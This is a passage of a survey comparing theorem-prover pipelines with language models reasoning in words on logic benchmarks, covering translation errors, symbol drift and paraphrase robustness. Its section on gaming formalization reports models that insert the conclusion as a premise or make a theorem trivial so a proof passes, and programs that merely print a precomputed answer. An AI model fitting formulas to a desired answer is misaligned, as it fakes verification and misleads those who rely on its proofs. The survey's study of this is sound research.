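LINC and step-by-step prompting scored so closely with GPT-4 on FOLIO that the difference could easily be chance. Olausson and colleagues therefore compared the two methods' mistakes. Of 182 problems, LINC alone got 29 wrong, step-by-step prompting alone got 24 wrong, and both got 21 wrong. Sixteen of those 21 problems had ambiguous or incorrect specifications. Someone who always knew which method to trust would have answered 161 of the 182 correctly, or 88%.

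LINC's typical mistake was to lose information. In one story, people who read books gain knowledge, and Harry reads "Walden". GPT-4's formulas applied the rule only to persons and books but left out that Harry is a person and that "Walden" is a book, so Prover9 couldn't prove that Harry gains knowledge. In another story, GPT-4 turned "Nazi German politician" into a single predicate, so Prover9 couldn't infer that the man was German. In both cases LINC answered "uncertain" when the right answer was "true".

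GPT-4 made mistakes in deduction when prompted to reason step by step. In one story, foreign students with an F1 visa must apply for permission to work, and Mike, a foreign student, must apply. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, although the rule does not imply that everyone who must apply has one. In another case, it wrote that there was no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then answered "false" instead of "uncertain".

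As a result, LINC answered "uncertain" more often than step-by-step prompting did, on 57% of the problems against 41%. When LINC did answer "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, against 81% for step-by-step prompting. But it found only 60% of the conclusions that were true or false, while step-by-step prompting found 75%. Someone using LINC to check an argument could rely heavily on a proof but much less on the absence of one. These figures come from a single model on short stories, but in other settings too, leaving something out of a translation should usually break a proof and only occasionally create a false one.

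### Translating a sentence in pieces

In the 2023 pipelines, a model translated a whole problem at once. Later designs divide the work into smaller steps, which are meant to be easier for a model to get right.

*Divide and Translate* (Ryu et al., 2024) presents CLOVER, a system that works out the logical structure of a sentence and splits it into simpler components. CLOVER then translates the components one after another, building up to the formula for the full sentence.

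According to the survey by Brunello and colleagues, CLOVER also uses a solver to choose between rival translations. If two candidate formulas are equivalent, it keeps either one. If not, the solver produces a counterexample, a situation in which one formula is true and the other false, and the language model judges which formula fits the sentence. For "Alice is not a student and does not like coffee", the candidates might be ¬Student(alice) ∧ ¬Likes(alice, coffee) and ¬(Student(alice) ∧ Likes(alice, coffee)). If Alice is a student who dislikes coffee, the sentence and the first formula are false, but the second formula is true. Judging the sentence in one such situation is much easier than comparing the formulas by eye. If both candidates contain the same mistake, however, there is no counterexample. Ryu and colleagues reported the best results up to that time on seven logical reasoning benchmarks,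 which again score answers rather than formulas.

*NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) goes further and never has the model write a formula. The model first decides whether a sentence states a single fact, contains a quantifier, or joins smaller sentences with a connective. It then removes only the outermost quantifier or connective, rewrites the rest as one or more sentences, and repeats the procedure on each. For example, the model takes the "all" off "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine", which leaves a clause about x, and then splits that clause into "x drinks" and "x is dependent", joined by "if". The result is a syntax tree with ∀ at the top, → below it, and Drink(x) and Dependent(x) at the bottom.

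Ordinary code then converts the tree into input for Z3 in two passes. The first pass finds and declares every name, variable and predicate, and the second writes the formulas. Because no language model writes the Z3 input, the conversion can't drop a parenthesis or leave a symbol undeclared.

Putra and colleagues tested the design on thirteen small open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. When they replaced Logic-LM's original translator with it, 99% of the formulas ran for every model, compared with 1% to 94% before, depending on the model. The models' average answer accuracy, which the paper calls "semantic correctness", rose from 23% to 69% on ProofWriter and from 18% to 37% on FOLIO.

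The FOLIO result is barely better than guessing. Almost all of the formulas ran, but most gave the wrong answer. For the strongest models, NL2Logic was less accurate than a rival method that lets the model write formulas but blocks ungrammatical symbols. With the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the rival method produced correct syntax 81% of the time and the right answer 61% of the time. NL2Logic produced correct syntax 99% of the time but the right answer only 40% of the time.

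Translating each sentence separately may explain part of this loss. If one sentence mentions a father and the next a parent, the model has no information that the two predicates should be related. Putra and colleagues also found that words with a hidden negation, such as "unable" and "unaware", cause translation errors. The paper itself appears to include such an error. One sentence says that Rina is either a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug or a non-student who is aware of it, but the printed formula is (Student(Rina) ∧ Aware(Rina)) ∨ (¬Student(Rina) ∧ ¬Aware(Rina)), which makes the student aware and the non-student unaware.

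### Checking reasoning that a model has already written

Pei and colleagues' system, FoVer, can also check a finished piece of reasoning by testing whether the stated premises support the conclusion. This is close to what someone checking a published argument would want.

A language model identifies the premises and the conclusion, plans the predicates in words and then writes a Python function for Z3. The function keeps three kinds of premise apart: the claims in the text, definitions that state how the predicates relate to each other, and, optionally, common knowledge that the text takes for granted. Before testing the conclusion, FoVer checks the claims for contradictions and stops if it finds one. If the definitions cause a contradiction, it removes the ones responsible. It also stops if the conclusion itself appears among the definitions or the common knowledge, because a model could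 otherwise make any argument valid by assuming what it was supposed to prove. (This never happened in the experiments.)

On 200 ProofWriter problems, FoVer with GPT-4o answered 95.5% correctly, compared with 43.5% for step-by-step prompting. The step-by-step figure looks low, since Pan and colleagues got 68% from the older GPT-4 on ProofWriter problems of similar depth, and models trained to reason at length do better still. Whenever FoVer's translation ran but its answer was marked wrong, Z3 had found a proof or a refutation and the dataset's answer was "unknown". Pei and colleagues examined such cases by hand and found that the mistakes were in the dataset.

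The more realistic test used REVEAL, a collection of step-by-step answers that language models wrote and people labelled as logically sound or not. Pei and colleagues took 120 answers for each of two question sets, MuSiQue and StrategyQA. They compared FoVer, with common knowledge added, to asking the same model directly whether the reasoning holds.

| Question set | Model | Asking directly (%) | FoVer (%) | FoVer, when the code ran (%) |
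|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-4o | 55.0 | 74.2 | 91.8 |
| MuSiQue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 | 78.3 | 84.7 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4o | 79.2 | 59.2 | 82.6 |
| StrategyQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.8 | 68.3 | 82.8 |

MuSiQue questions are about concrete facts, such as who founded a company or where a person was born, and FoVer is clearly better there. StrategyQA questions are vaguer. One answer, for example, depends on whether something is "longer than every number discovered in Pi". On this set, 28% of GPT-4o's translations failed to run, and FoVer did worse than asking the question directly. The arguments people most want to check are often more like those in StrategyQA than those in MuSiQue.

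### Announced and silent failures

This table shows how often each pipeline failed with a warning and how often it failed silently, meaning that its formulas ran but gave a wrong answer. The numbers are calculated from the published figures and are rounded percentages of all problems.

| Pipeline and model | Dataset | Right answer | Announced failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, GPT-4, no retries | FOLIO | 64 | 20 | 16 |
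| Logic-LM, GPT-4, with retries | FOLIO | 69 | 14 | 17 |
| LINC, GPT-4 | FOLIO | 73 | 2 | 25 |
| FoVer, GPT-4o, general prompt | FOLIO | 62 | 22 | 16 |
| FoVer, GPT-4o, prompt adapted to FOLIO | FOLIO | 70 | 4 | 26 |
| NL2Logic inside Logic-LM, Gemma 2 27B | FOLIO | 41 | 1 | 58 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4, no retries | ProntoQA | 83 | 0 | 17 |
| SatLM, code-davinci-002 | Equations (GSM-Sys) | 69 | 10 | 21 |
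| SatLM, code-davinci-002 | Family relationships (CLUTRR) | 68 | 24 | 8 |

The silent column is approximate. Some answers in FOLIO's key are wrong, so a few of these failures are really successes. The column also leaves out wrong translations that happen to give the right answer, like the one about Karen's downloads.

Getting more formulas to run doesn't make them correct. With retries, 12 more of Logic-LM's 204 FOLIO problems ran, but only about 9 of those came out right. The other 3 or so had previously failed with an error and now gave a wrong answer without one. Pei and colleagues saw something similar with FoVer. GPT-4o kept confusing types of object, such as people and places, which caused errors when the code ran. When the researchers added an example that treats everything as one type, failures with an error fell by 18 percentage points, but right answers rose by only 8, and wrong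 answers without an error rose by 10.

LINC's voting also hides translation failures that raise an error. With GPT-4, 13% of individual translations had syntax errors, but only 2% of final results were syntax errors, because one usable translation out of ten is enough to produce an answer.

When a pipeline detects a failure, it can try again, switch to another method or decline to answer. SatLM detects more kinds of failure than the other systems. Besides code that doesn't run, it reports premises that contradict each other and premises that allow several answers. On the family relationship problems, it found contradictory premises in 15.5% of cases and gave no answer to those. A syntax check alone would have missed these contradictions. When SatLM did answer, it was right 90% of the time.

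The case for pipelines is weakest when a translation fails silently, because the human reader is then the last safeguard. Experiments on these systems score answers but don't measure how often people who check the formulas find the mistakes. People trained in logic wrote FOLIO's faulty reference formulas, which gives some reason to doubt that readers would catch such errors. To catch the mistake in the Netflix translation, which looks fine and has just helped produce the right answer, a reader would have to notice that NetflixShow(x) is part of one side of the "if and only if" when it should be a condition on the whole statement.

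## The case for reasoning directly in words

In the 2023 pipelines, leaving the deductions to a prover helped because GPT-4 often drew conclusions that didn't follow. Models since trained to reason at length before answering make far fewer such mistakes. But a pipeline still has to get every formula right, because a prover can't recover a detail that a formula leaves out. A model that reasons in words can return to the original sentence at any point. On this view, translating for a prover now introduces errors that good models would otherwise avoid, and it prevents only deductive mistakes that they rarely make.

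### How far models get without a prover

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,880 logic problems of adjustable difficulty. Each problem starts as a chain of 5 to 20 rules, such as "every P is Q" and "every Q is R". A program then adds 5 to 20 extra conditions ("and") or alternatives ("or") to the rules. It also mixes in up to 20 distractors, which are rules that share predicates with the chain but don't affect the answer. A language model words the rules as statements about food, animals, universities or mathematics. The tested models had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" without a prover.

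| Model | All problems (%) | No distractors (%) | 20 distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.4 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2 | 97.2 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 90.9 | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0 | 85.9 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 76.2 | 87.7 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5 | 76.7 | 50.4 |
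| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 60.3 | 68.1 | 54.7 |

Reasoning at length raised GPT-5.4's score by 37 points. Without it, the model answered "unknown" to 88% of the problems whose correct answer was "false". The two best models, both from early 2026, were almost as accurate on the longest and most complicated chains as on the simplest. By the same comparison, Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 13. Distractors reduce accuracy more than length does. When the researchers added 600 tokens (word fragments) of filler to the distractor-free problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by one point, while 20 distractors lowered it by 26.

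Reasoning in words leads to some mistakes that a prover can't make. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 97% on the university problems but only 78% on the mathematics problems, which have the same logical structure. In one of them, the premises imply that every natural number is even, and the conclusion is that no natural number is a Mersenne number (one less than a power of two). The premises don't define Mersenne numbers, so the correct answer is "unknown". The model used its knowledge that Mersenne numbers are odd and answered "true".

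The high scores don't show that a prover would have done worse. To check the wording, Zheng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 translate each problem back into logic, and they kept only problems for which a prover then gave the right answer. This pipeline had therefore solved every problem in the set, while the same model scored 91% when reasoning in words. The comparison is unfair to reasoning in words, because the researchers reworded or discarded the problems that the pipeline got wrong. This filtering also means that the remaining sentences are unusually easy to translate.

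### The same questions with and without a solver

A fairer test has the same model answer the same questions both in words and through a solver. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on five models. For the solver answers, each model wrote a program in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers such as Z3, and Z3 ran it. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy for answers in words, then for answers with Z3.

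| Model | ProofWriter | ProntoQA | FOLIO | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 88.9 / 94.2 | 100 / 99.8 | 94.5 / 50.0 | 78.3 / 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.6 / 58.0 | 100 / 45.0 | 93.3 / 59.6 | 82.9 / 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2 / 49.4 | 99.4 / 74.4 | 92.5 / 52.0 | 85.8 / 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.0 / 66.6 | 98.2 / 90.0 | 90.1 / 56.3 | 71.9 / 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 40.6 / 75.4 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 90.2 / 73.2 | 67.6 / 45.0 |

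The solver raised the scores of three of the five models on ProofWriter, and it helped most where the model was weakest when reasoning in words. On FOLIO, it lowered every model's score by 17 to 45 points. It also lowered four of the five scores on StrategyQA, whose questions depend on unstated facts.

The ProntoQA column suggests that translation can lower accuracy for reasons other than lost meaning. Its sentences are about as easy to translate as English gets, yet DeepSeek-V3 fell from 100% to 45%, while the much weaker Flash-Lite lost nothing. The difficulty of the English can't explain that drop, which may have come from how the model wrote its programs. DeepSeek-R1's 49% on ProofWriter is also far below the 95.5% that FoVer reached with GPT-4o on its sample of that dataset. A better pipeline would probably have narrowed many of these gaps.

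The FOLIO scores for reasoning in words are also surprising. Flash-Lite scored 90% on FOLIO but only 41% on ProofWriter, whose sentences are simpler, and Pei and colleagues measured 75% on FOLIO for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models may have seen some of FOLIO's answers in training.

If someone could tell in advance which programs were wrong, they could use the solver only where it was reliable and answer the other questions in words. Ganguly and colleagues sampled many programs for the same question and measured how much their grammatical structure varied. Using this measure, they could distinguish a wrong program from a right one in 93% of comparisons for o3-mini on ProofWriter, although the model made so few mistakes there that the figure depends on a handful of programs. On StrategyQA, the figure was 74%.

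### Where search and world knowledge matter

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared the two methods using GPT-4o, a model without the newer training in long reasoning. On EntailmentBank, which requires combining known facts to reach a hypothesis, GPT-4o scored 82% when it reasoned in words and 27% when it wrote programs in the logic language Prolog. The programs often left out a connecting rule that a reader would supply without noticing.

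The solver did better on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house and what they own. GPT-4o solved 28% of these in words and 72% by writing a Python program for a constraint solver. But the Python prompt included a worked example, and without one GPT-4o solved only 38% this way.

Both methods got worse as the number of possible arrangements grew, but answering in words failed much sooner. The solver's lead was therefore widest on mid-sized puzzles. The table's scores for answering in words are from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did slightly better than GPT-4o on these puzzles.

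| Houses × attributes | Possible arrangements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in words (%) | GPT-4o, with solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 × 3 | 216 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| 4 × 4 | about 330,000 | 10 | 75 |
| 5 × 5 | about 25 billion | 0 | 42.5 |
| 6 × 6 | about 140 million billion | 0 | 12.5 |

Models trained to reason at length have removed much of the advantage of using a solver. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested six models on 100 problems of each of four kinds: ZebraLogic puzzles, calendar planning, trip planning and meeting planning. All four kinds require search, which should favor a solver. For the four reasoning models, however, answering in words beat writing a program in 12 of 16 combinations of model and problem type. For the other two models, it did so in 4 of 8.

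The programs also became less accurate as the number of constraints grew. In 10 of the 12 combinations that the researchers examined, accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half that on the fifth with the fewest. Most of the errors they examined by hand were misstated constraints, and some were copying mistakes, such as writing 9:16 instead of 9:18 for a meeting time. The solver can't detect these errors.

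Reasoning in words is still the better choice for problems that need world knowledge, although the model may also use knowledge it was supposed to ignore, as with the Mersenne numbers. The older advice to use a solver for long problems is now doubtful, because the best models handle 20 steps and 40 rules in words, and a longer problem gives a translator more chances to make a mistake.

### Answers first, formulas second

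A model that can solve a problem in words may do so before it writes any formulas, and the formal version may then just repeat the answer. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, looked for this in 2,000 runs of three reasoning models on scheduling, grid puzzles and block stacking. The models were prompted to write a program and let it solve the problem, but in 85% of runs they did some of the solving themselves first, and in 77% they reached a complete answer.

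Most of the programs then worked out the answer afresh. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) took something from the earlier answer:

- 47 simply printed it.
- 88 had some of its choices written in.
- 28 set up the search so that it would find that answer.

One of the paper's examples is to seat Ann, Bob and Cy in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. A proper program states these two constraints and searches for an arrangement that satisfies them. A program that just prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3" gets the same score but doesn't prove that the answer is correct. When the answer reached in words was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were also wrong, while 32% of the 84 programs that ran a search were right.

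These results support both sides. In 88% of cases, the programs that searched for themselves gave exactly the answer the model had already reached, so the solver usually repeated the model's work. But the model didn't need to solve a problem first to write a good program for it. When the researchers replaced the values in each problem with placeholders and supplied the values only when the program ran, advance solving fell by 97% and accuracy didn't drop.

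In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models write first-order logic formulas to fit a given answer. They had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 problems, 203 of them from FOLIO, and write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. In one test, they asked a model to prove a conclusion true and, separately, to prove it false. If both proofs succeed, either the premises contradict each other or the model has changed its translation to suit the request.

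Both proofs succeeded for only 7 to 11 of the FOLIO problems, depending on the model and prompt, mostly because the dataset's own premises contradicted each other. Excluding those problems left at most four. The models usually reported failure rather than force a proof, even when the prompt included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

The results changed when the researchers split the task in two, so that a model first wrote the formulas and then had to prove the conclusion without altering them. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, and in 59 of these it added the conclusion itself as a premise. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the formulas at the second step, but at the first step it sometimes wrote formulas that made the proof easier. In one example, the story states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at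 the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a premise linking Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that treating Tokyo as the event would make the theorem trivial, and then did so. The proof succeeded because the premise and the conclusion had become the same formula.

There is evidence that models sometimes fit formulas to an answer, but this appears to be uncommon when a model translates and proves in one pass. The true rate could be higher, because Kim and colleagues used another language model to judge the formulas, and it missed the Tokyo substitution.

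### What a correct answer leaves out

Defenders of the formal step can accept most of these scores and still object that a correct answer in words comes without a proof. The model's written reasoning is a poor substitute because no program can certify its steps and it can be very long. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 12,500 tokens for an average problem in the QMFOL test. The full reasoning is also often unavailable. Amonkar and colleagues had to leave Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini out of their 2026 study because the models' developers release at most a summary of it.

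The steps of a disputed argument may matter more than the verdict. Someone who rejects the conclusion is unlikely to change their mind because a model calls the argument valid. They will want to know which premises it depends on so they can decide which one to reject. A formal proof lists those premises, and a program has already checked everything else. In the Tokyo example, a reader of the Lean file could see that a premise and the conclusion are identical, whereas the same leap from "Tokyo" to "the last summer Olympics" would look natural in a prose answer. This advantage depends on someone reading the formulas, which is impossible if the program prints only an answer.

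To settle the dispute, researchers would need to test the same current model on the same ordinary arguments with the model reasoning in words, with a prover using the model's formulas, and with the model reasoning from its own formulas. The third condition would help separate the accuracy lost in translation from the accuracy gained by using a prover. The problems would need a corrected answer key, and they should vary separately in the number of steps, the number of premises and the amount of unstated knowledge. Each method should have the same limits on tokens and attempts. To stop the model from fitting its formulas to an answer, the researchers could fix the vocabulary from the whole text, then have the model translate the premises without seeing the conclusion.

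Besides measuring accuracy, the researchers should test whether formulas help readers find errors, by planting errors in some of the arguments and giving readers either the model's prose or its formulas and proof. If readers found no more errors with the formulas than with the prose, the main remaining argument for the formal step would fail. If they found many more, the formal step could be worth using even where it lowers accuracy.

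## Whether rewording a text changes its translation

Writers often use several words for the same thing, but a theorem prover can connect two sentences only if their formulas share a symbol. Here is a short argument with a translation that looks reasonable line by line:

| English | First-order logic |
|---|---|
| Every student has a library card. | ∀x (Student(x) → HasCard(x)) |
| Maria is a pupil. | Pupil(maria) |
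| Therefore, Maria has a library card. | HasCard(maria) |

The prover will return "unknown" because nothing in the formulas connects Student with Pupil, so they allow Maria to be a pupil without being a student. If the second line had used the word "student", the proof would have taken one step. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, call this problem symbol drift, where a translator uses different symbols for one concept because the text words it differently.

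Drift that splits one concept into two predicates, such as Student and Pupil, can break a proof but can't by itself create one. If a conclusion follows from formulas that contain both predicates, it still follows when Student replaces every Pupil, because entailment depends only on form. Splitting a concept therefore turns some answers of "true" or "false" into "unknown" and leaves correct answers of "unknown" unchanged. A reader may mistake the resulting "unknown" for a sign that the argument is bad.

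### How much accuracy rewording costs

In a small initial test, Li and colleagues reworded problems from existing datasets by hand, making at most two changes to each, and had GPT-4 translate them using the prompts from Logic-LM. The table gives the average drop in answer accuracy, with invented examples of each kind of change.

| Kind of rewording | Example | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect reference | "Maria" becomes "she" | 27 |
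| Synonym | "student" becomes "pupil" | 22 |
| Part of speech | "is kind" becomes "shows kindness" | 13 |
| Sentence structure | "Tom chased the cat" becomes "the cat was chased by Tom" | 11 |

Indirect reference caused the largest drop, 33 points on ProntoQA. A translator has to link "she" to Maria, for example, and if it creates a new name instead, none of the facts already given about Maria apply to that name.

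The researchers then automated the rewording to build a benchmark called SoLT. Their program looks for expressions that occur at least twice in a problem, since these link the sentences. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and short paraphrases from a similar database, PPDB. A language model rewrites whole sentences. An embedding model then compares each new sentence with the original, and the program discards any with a similarity below 0.90. Finally, a language model picks one version of each sentence so that each concept appears in as many different wordings as possible.

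Three annotators with PhD-level expertise checked whether the rewording kept the meaning. They compared 100 pairs of problems from each dataset and rated them from 1 to 5 for clarity and for unchanged meaning, reasoning and answer. The averages ranged from 4.3 to 4.9, where 4 means minor flaws. Li and colleagues also report high embedding similarities, but they had already used one of the two embedding models to filter out dissimilar sentences. The most useful check was to have people solve the problems, and the rewording barely affected their accuracy. They got 188 of 200 reworded problems right, compared with 192 of the originals (the paper prints a total of 196, but its entries add up to 192).

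It troubled the pipelines a great deal. These are answer accuracies in percent. MenTaL is a remedy described below.

| Dataset | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, reworded | GPT-4, reworded, MenTaL | DeepSeek-V3, original | DeepSeek-V3, reworded | DeepSeek-V3, reworded, MenTaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 73.8 | 44.2 | 68.3 | 72.5 | 22.1 | 61.3 |
| ProverQA | 86.8 | 58.2 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 50.9 | 79.7 |
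| ProntoQA | 90.5 | 46.4 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 57.2 | 94.1 |
| Ordering puzzles | 96.0 | 72.0 | 82.8 | 89.6 | 59.1 | 80.5 |
| ProofWriter, Prover9 | 95.5 | 65.4 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 53.0 | 87.2 |
| ProofWriter, PyKE | 83.4 | 58.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 50.7 | 77.9 |

On average, GPT-4 lost 30 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 37. (The paper's text gives an average fall from 51% to 24%, which doesn't match its table.) In a further test on ProofWriter, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers reworded more sentences in each problem.

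GPT-4's formulas usually still parsed and ran, but the number of wrong answers rose sharply, and these made up most of the new failures. The ordering puzzles were an exception because their solver requires a program to define every variable before using it. When GPT-4 gave an object a second name, the solver often stopped with an error.

DeepSeek-V3's 22% on FOLIO is suspiciously low. *Prove What You Can* reports that 65 of the 182 answers are "unknown" in the version of FOLIO's validation set that *LINC* used, so a program that always answered "unknown" would score 36%. Drift makes "unknown" answers more likely, so it is unlikely to explain a score below 36% by itself. Some translations may have failed to run, or the rewording may have changed the meaning of more problems than the checks suggest.

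### Counting the extra symbols

To measure drift directly, Li and colleagues define a Symbol Dispersion Score:

SDS = (1/|V|) × Σ (|f(v)| − 1)

Here V is the set of concepts in the texts, and f(v) is the set of symbols that the translation uses for the concept v. The score is the average number of extra symbols per concept. The argument about Maria has three concepts: being a student, having a library card, and Maria herself. Being a student has two symbols and the others have one each, so the score is (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.33. If the last line had called Maria "the girl" and the translation had used a second symbol for her, the score would be (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

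On the original FOLIO texts, GPT-4 scored 0.02, so it almost never drifted. On the reworded ones it scored 0.34, about the same as the argument about Maria. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 0.05 to 0.50. A modest score can accompany a large loss of accuracy, because a single surplus symbol breaks a proof if it falls on a link the proof needs.

The score goes up when a translator gives one concept two symbols, but not when it gives two concepts the same symbol, so a translator that used the same predicate for everything would get a perfect score of 0.

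### Why a table works better than an instruction

Li and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the model to use the same symbol for the same concept. They also changed the worked examples in the prompt to show different wordings sharing a symbol. Neither accuracy nor the dispersion score improved significantly. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar failure on an easier task. Models choosing names for predicates treated variants such as "lessThan" and "less than" as different names, even when explicitly told to treat them as equal, and the researchers had to standardise the names by hand.

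MenTaL, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, has the model write down its choices. While translating, the model keeps a table that lists each concept, the expressions the text has used for it, and its symbol. When it meets a new expression, it compares it with the table and does one of three things:

- If the concept is new, it adds a row with a new symbol.
- If the expression means the same as one in the table, it adds the expression to that row and reuses the symbol.
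- If the expression partly overlaps with one in the table, it breaks the more complex concept into simpler parts. For example, PopularShow(x) becomes Popular(x) ∧ Show(x) once the text also mentions shows in general.

The model then revises its earlier formulas to match. In the argument about Maria, "student" and "pupil" would share a row with the symbol Student, so the second formula would become Student(maria) and the proof would succeed.

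With worked examples of such tables in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on the reworded FOLIO problems rose from 44.2% to 68.3%, and its dispersion score fell from 0.34 to 0.05. Averaged over all six rows of the results table, its accuracy rose from 57% to 81%. GPT-4 reached 90% with MenTaL on the original wording, so rewording still lowered its accuracy by about nine points. The method also uses 1.3 times as many input tokens and 2.1 times as many output tokens as translating directly.

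Small models couldn't follow the procedure from examples alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B often produced badly formatted output, and its accuracy on the original ProverQA problems fell from 62% to 45%. After training on 600 translations that stronger models had made with MenTaL, its accuracy on the reworded FOLIO problems rose to 40%, compared with 13% after training on the same number of ordinary translations. The improvement therefore came from the tables and not simply from training on more translations.

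Li and colleagues also examined errors on the reworded ProofWriter problems by hand. MenTaL fixed about half of them by making the symbols consistent. In most of the remaining errors, the model had mistranslated how the concepts relate to each other, which a concept table can't fix.

Systems that translate one sentence at a time, or even smaller pieces, are poorly suited to keeping symbols consistent. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the reworded problems, it averaged 50% with CLOVER's method, which splits sentences into components, and 57% when it translated each problem directly. Putra and colleagues have the model reduce every word to its base form, which makes "drinks" and "drinking" the same predicate but leaves "student" and "pupil" as different ones.

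### Do newer models still drift?

All the models in the SoLT study date from January 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published SoLT results for the leading models of late 2026. The study includes one model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as poorly as GPT-4 on the reworded problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 55% with CLOVER's method, compared with 50% for GPT-4, and 58% with an extended version of Logic-LM that revises its translations in several rounds, compared with 59% for GPT-4.

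The closest evidence on newer models is indirect. In *Prove What You Can* (November 2026), five current models from different developers wrote proofs in words, and a pipeline translated each step separately for Prover9 to check. The prover rejected 28.7% of the 265 steps that the models had labelled as restating a claim in other words, but only 2.8% of the steps that applied an "if … then" rule. The 28.7% is an upper limit on the effect of translation drift, because some of these steps were not really restatements. In one, a model went from "Beijing is in Northern China" to "Beijing is not in southern China", which the prover correctly rejected because no premise rules out being in both.

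A ProverQA problem about a snake called Forest shows drift more clearly, even though nobody had reworded its text. One premise is about "any snake" that is stealthy or agile, and another begins "If Forest is a carnivorous snake". The translation used Snake(x) for the first and CarnivorousSnake(forest) for the second, and the prover could not complete the proof. It succeeded only when given both the premise that Forest is a snake and the premise that Forest is a carnivorous snake if it is carnivorous (Carnivorous(forest) → CarnivorousSnake(forest)).

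There are signs of the same weakness when models translate engineering requirements into linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six models on this task and found a persistent weakness in choosing basic propositions and reusing them where the text repeats an idea.

None of these studies compares pipelines with models that reason in words on reworded problems, a comparison that would help show whether the formal step is worthwhile. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) made that comparison for another harmless change, adding irrelevant sentences. The models that reasoned in words kept an average accuracy of 73% to 74%, while the methods that translated into logic lost more accuracy, especially when the extra sentences looked like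 logic and led the model to formalise them.

### Paraphrased mathematics

Mathematicians who want to translate theorems into proof-checking languages such as Lean and Isabelle face a similar question. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) took formal statements from two collections of problems and had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet put them into words. Both models then translated these paraphrases and the original English into formal statements.

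Rewording changed the results, often for the better. Claude's first attempt at Lean code compiled for 37% of the original statements, 45% of GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases and 47% of Claude's own paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 10% to 7% with either set of paraphrases. The improvements probably occurred because the models were given the formal statements when they wrote the paraphrases, so the new wording may have been closer to the code than a textbook's would be.

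Moore and Shah check whether the code compiles and compute its BLEU score, but neither measure can show whether a translation kept its meaning. Well-formed code compiles even if it expresses the wrong theorem. BLEU counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with the reference, so replacing ≤ with ≥ would hardly change the score, and a correct translation written differently could score badly.

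Feng, Lou and Sharma used better controls in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026). They wrote 60 fixed rules that each change one feature of the text, for instance replacing "if … then" with "whenever", or "abelian group" with its synonym "commutative group". They tested GPT-5.4, three older OpenAI models and three small specialised models. A program then searched for proofs that the translations before and after each change were equivalent. Most of the mismatches arose because at least one of the two translations didn't compile. When both compiled, they were usually almost identical.

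Their percentages are less reliable than this general finding. They report that 19% to 56% of pairs were equivalent, depending on the model and the collection. By their definition, a pair can count as equivalent only if both translations compile, yet another table shows that both compiled in only 7% to 21% of cases. Replacing a term with a synonym looks especially harmful on one collection, where 5% of pairs were equivalent, but that figure is based on only 20 pairs.

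One of their examples shows how hard such tests are to mark. The statement is that the integers modulo n are not a group under multiplication. When the researchers changed "Prove that" to "We show that", OpenAI's o3 produced a different formula, which they count as an error because it no longer matches the reference. But the reference means that the set isn't a group under any operation, which is false because it is a group under addition. The new formula is arguably a better translation, since it means that some element has no multiplicative inverse, which is true and is the reason the English statement holds.

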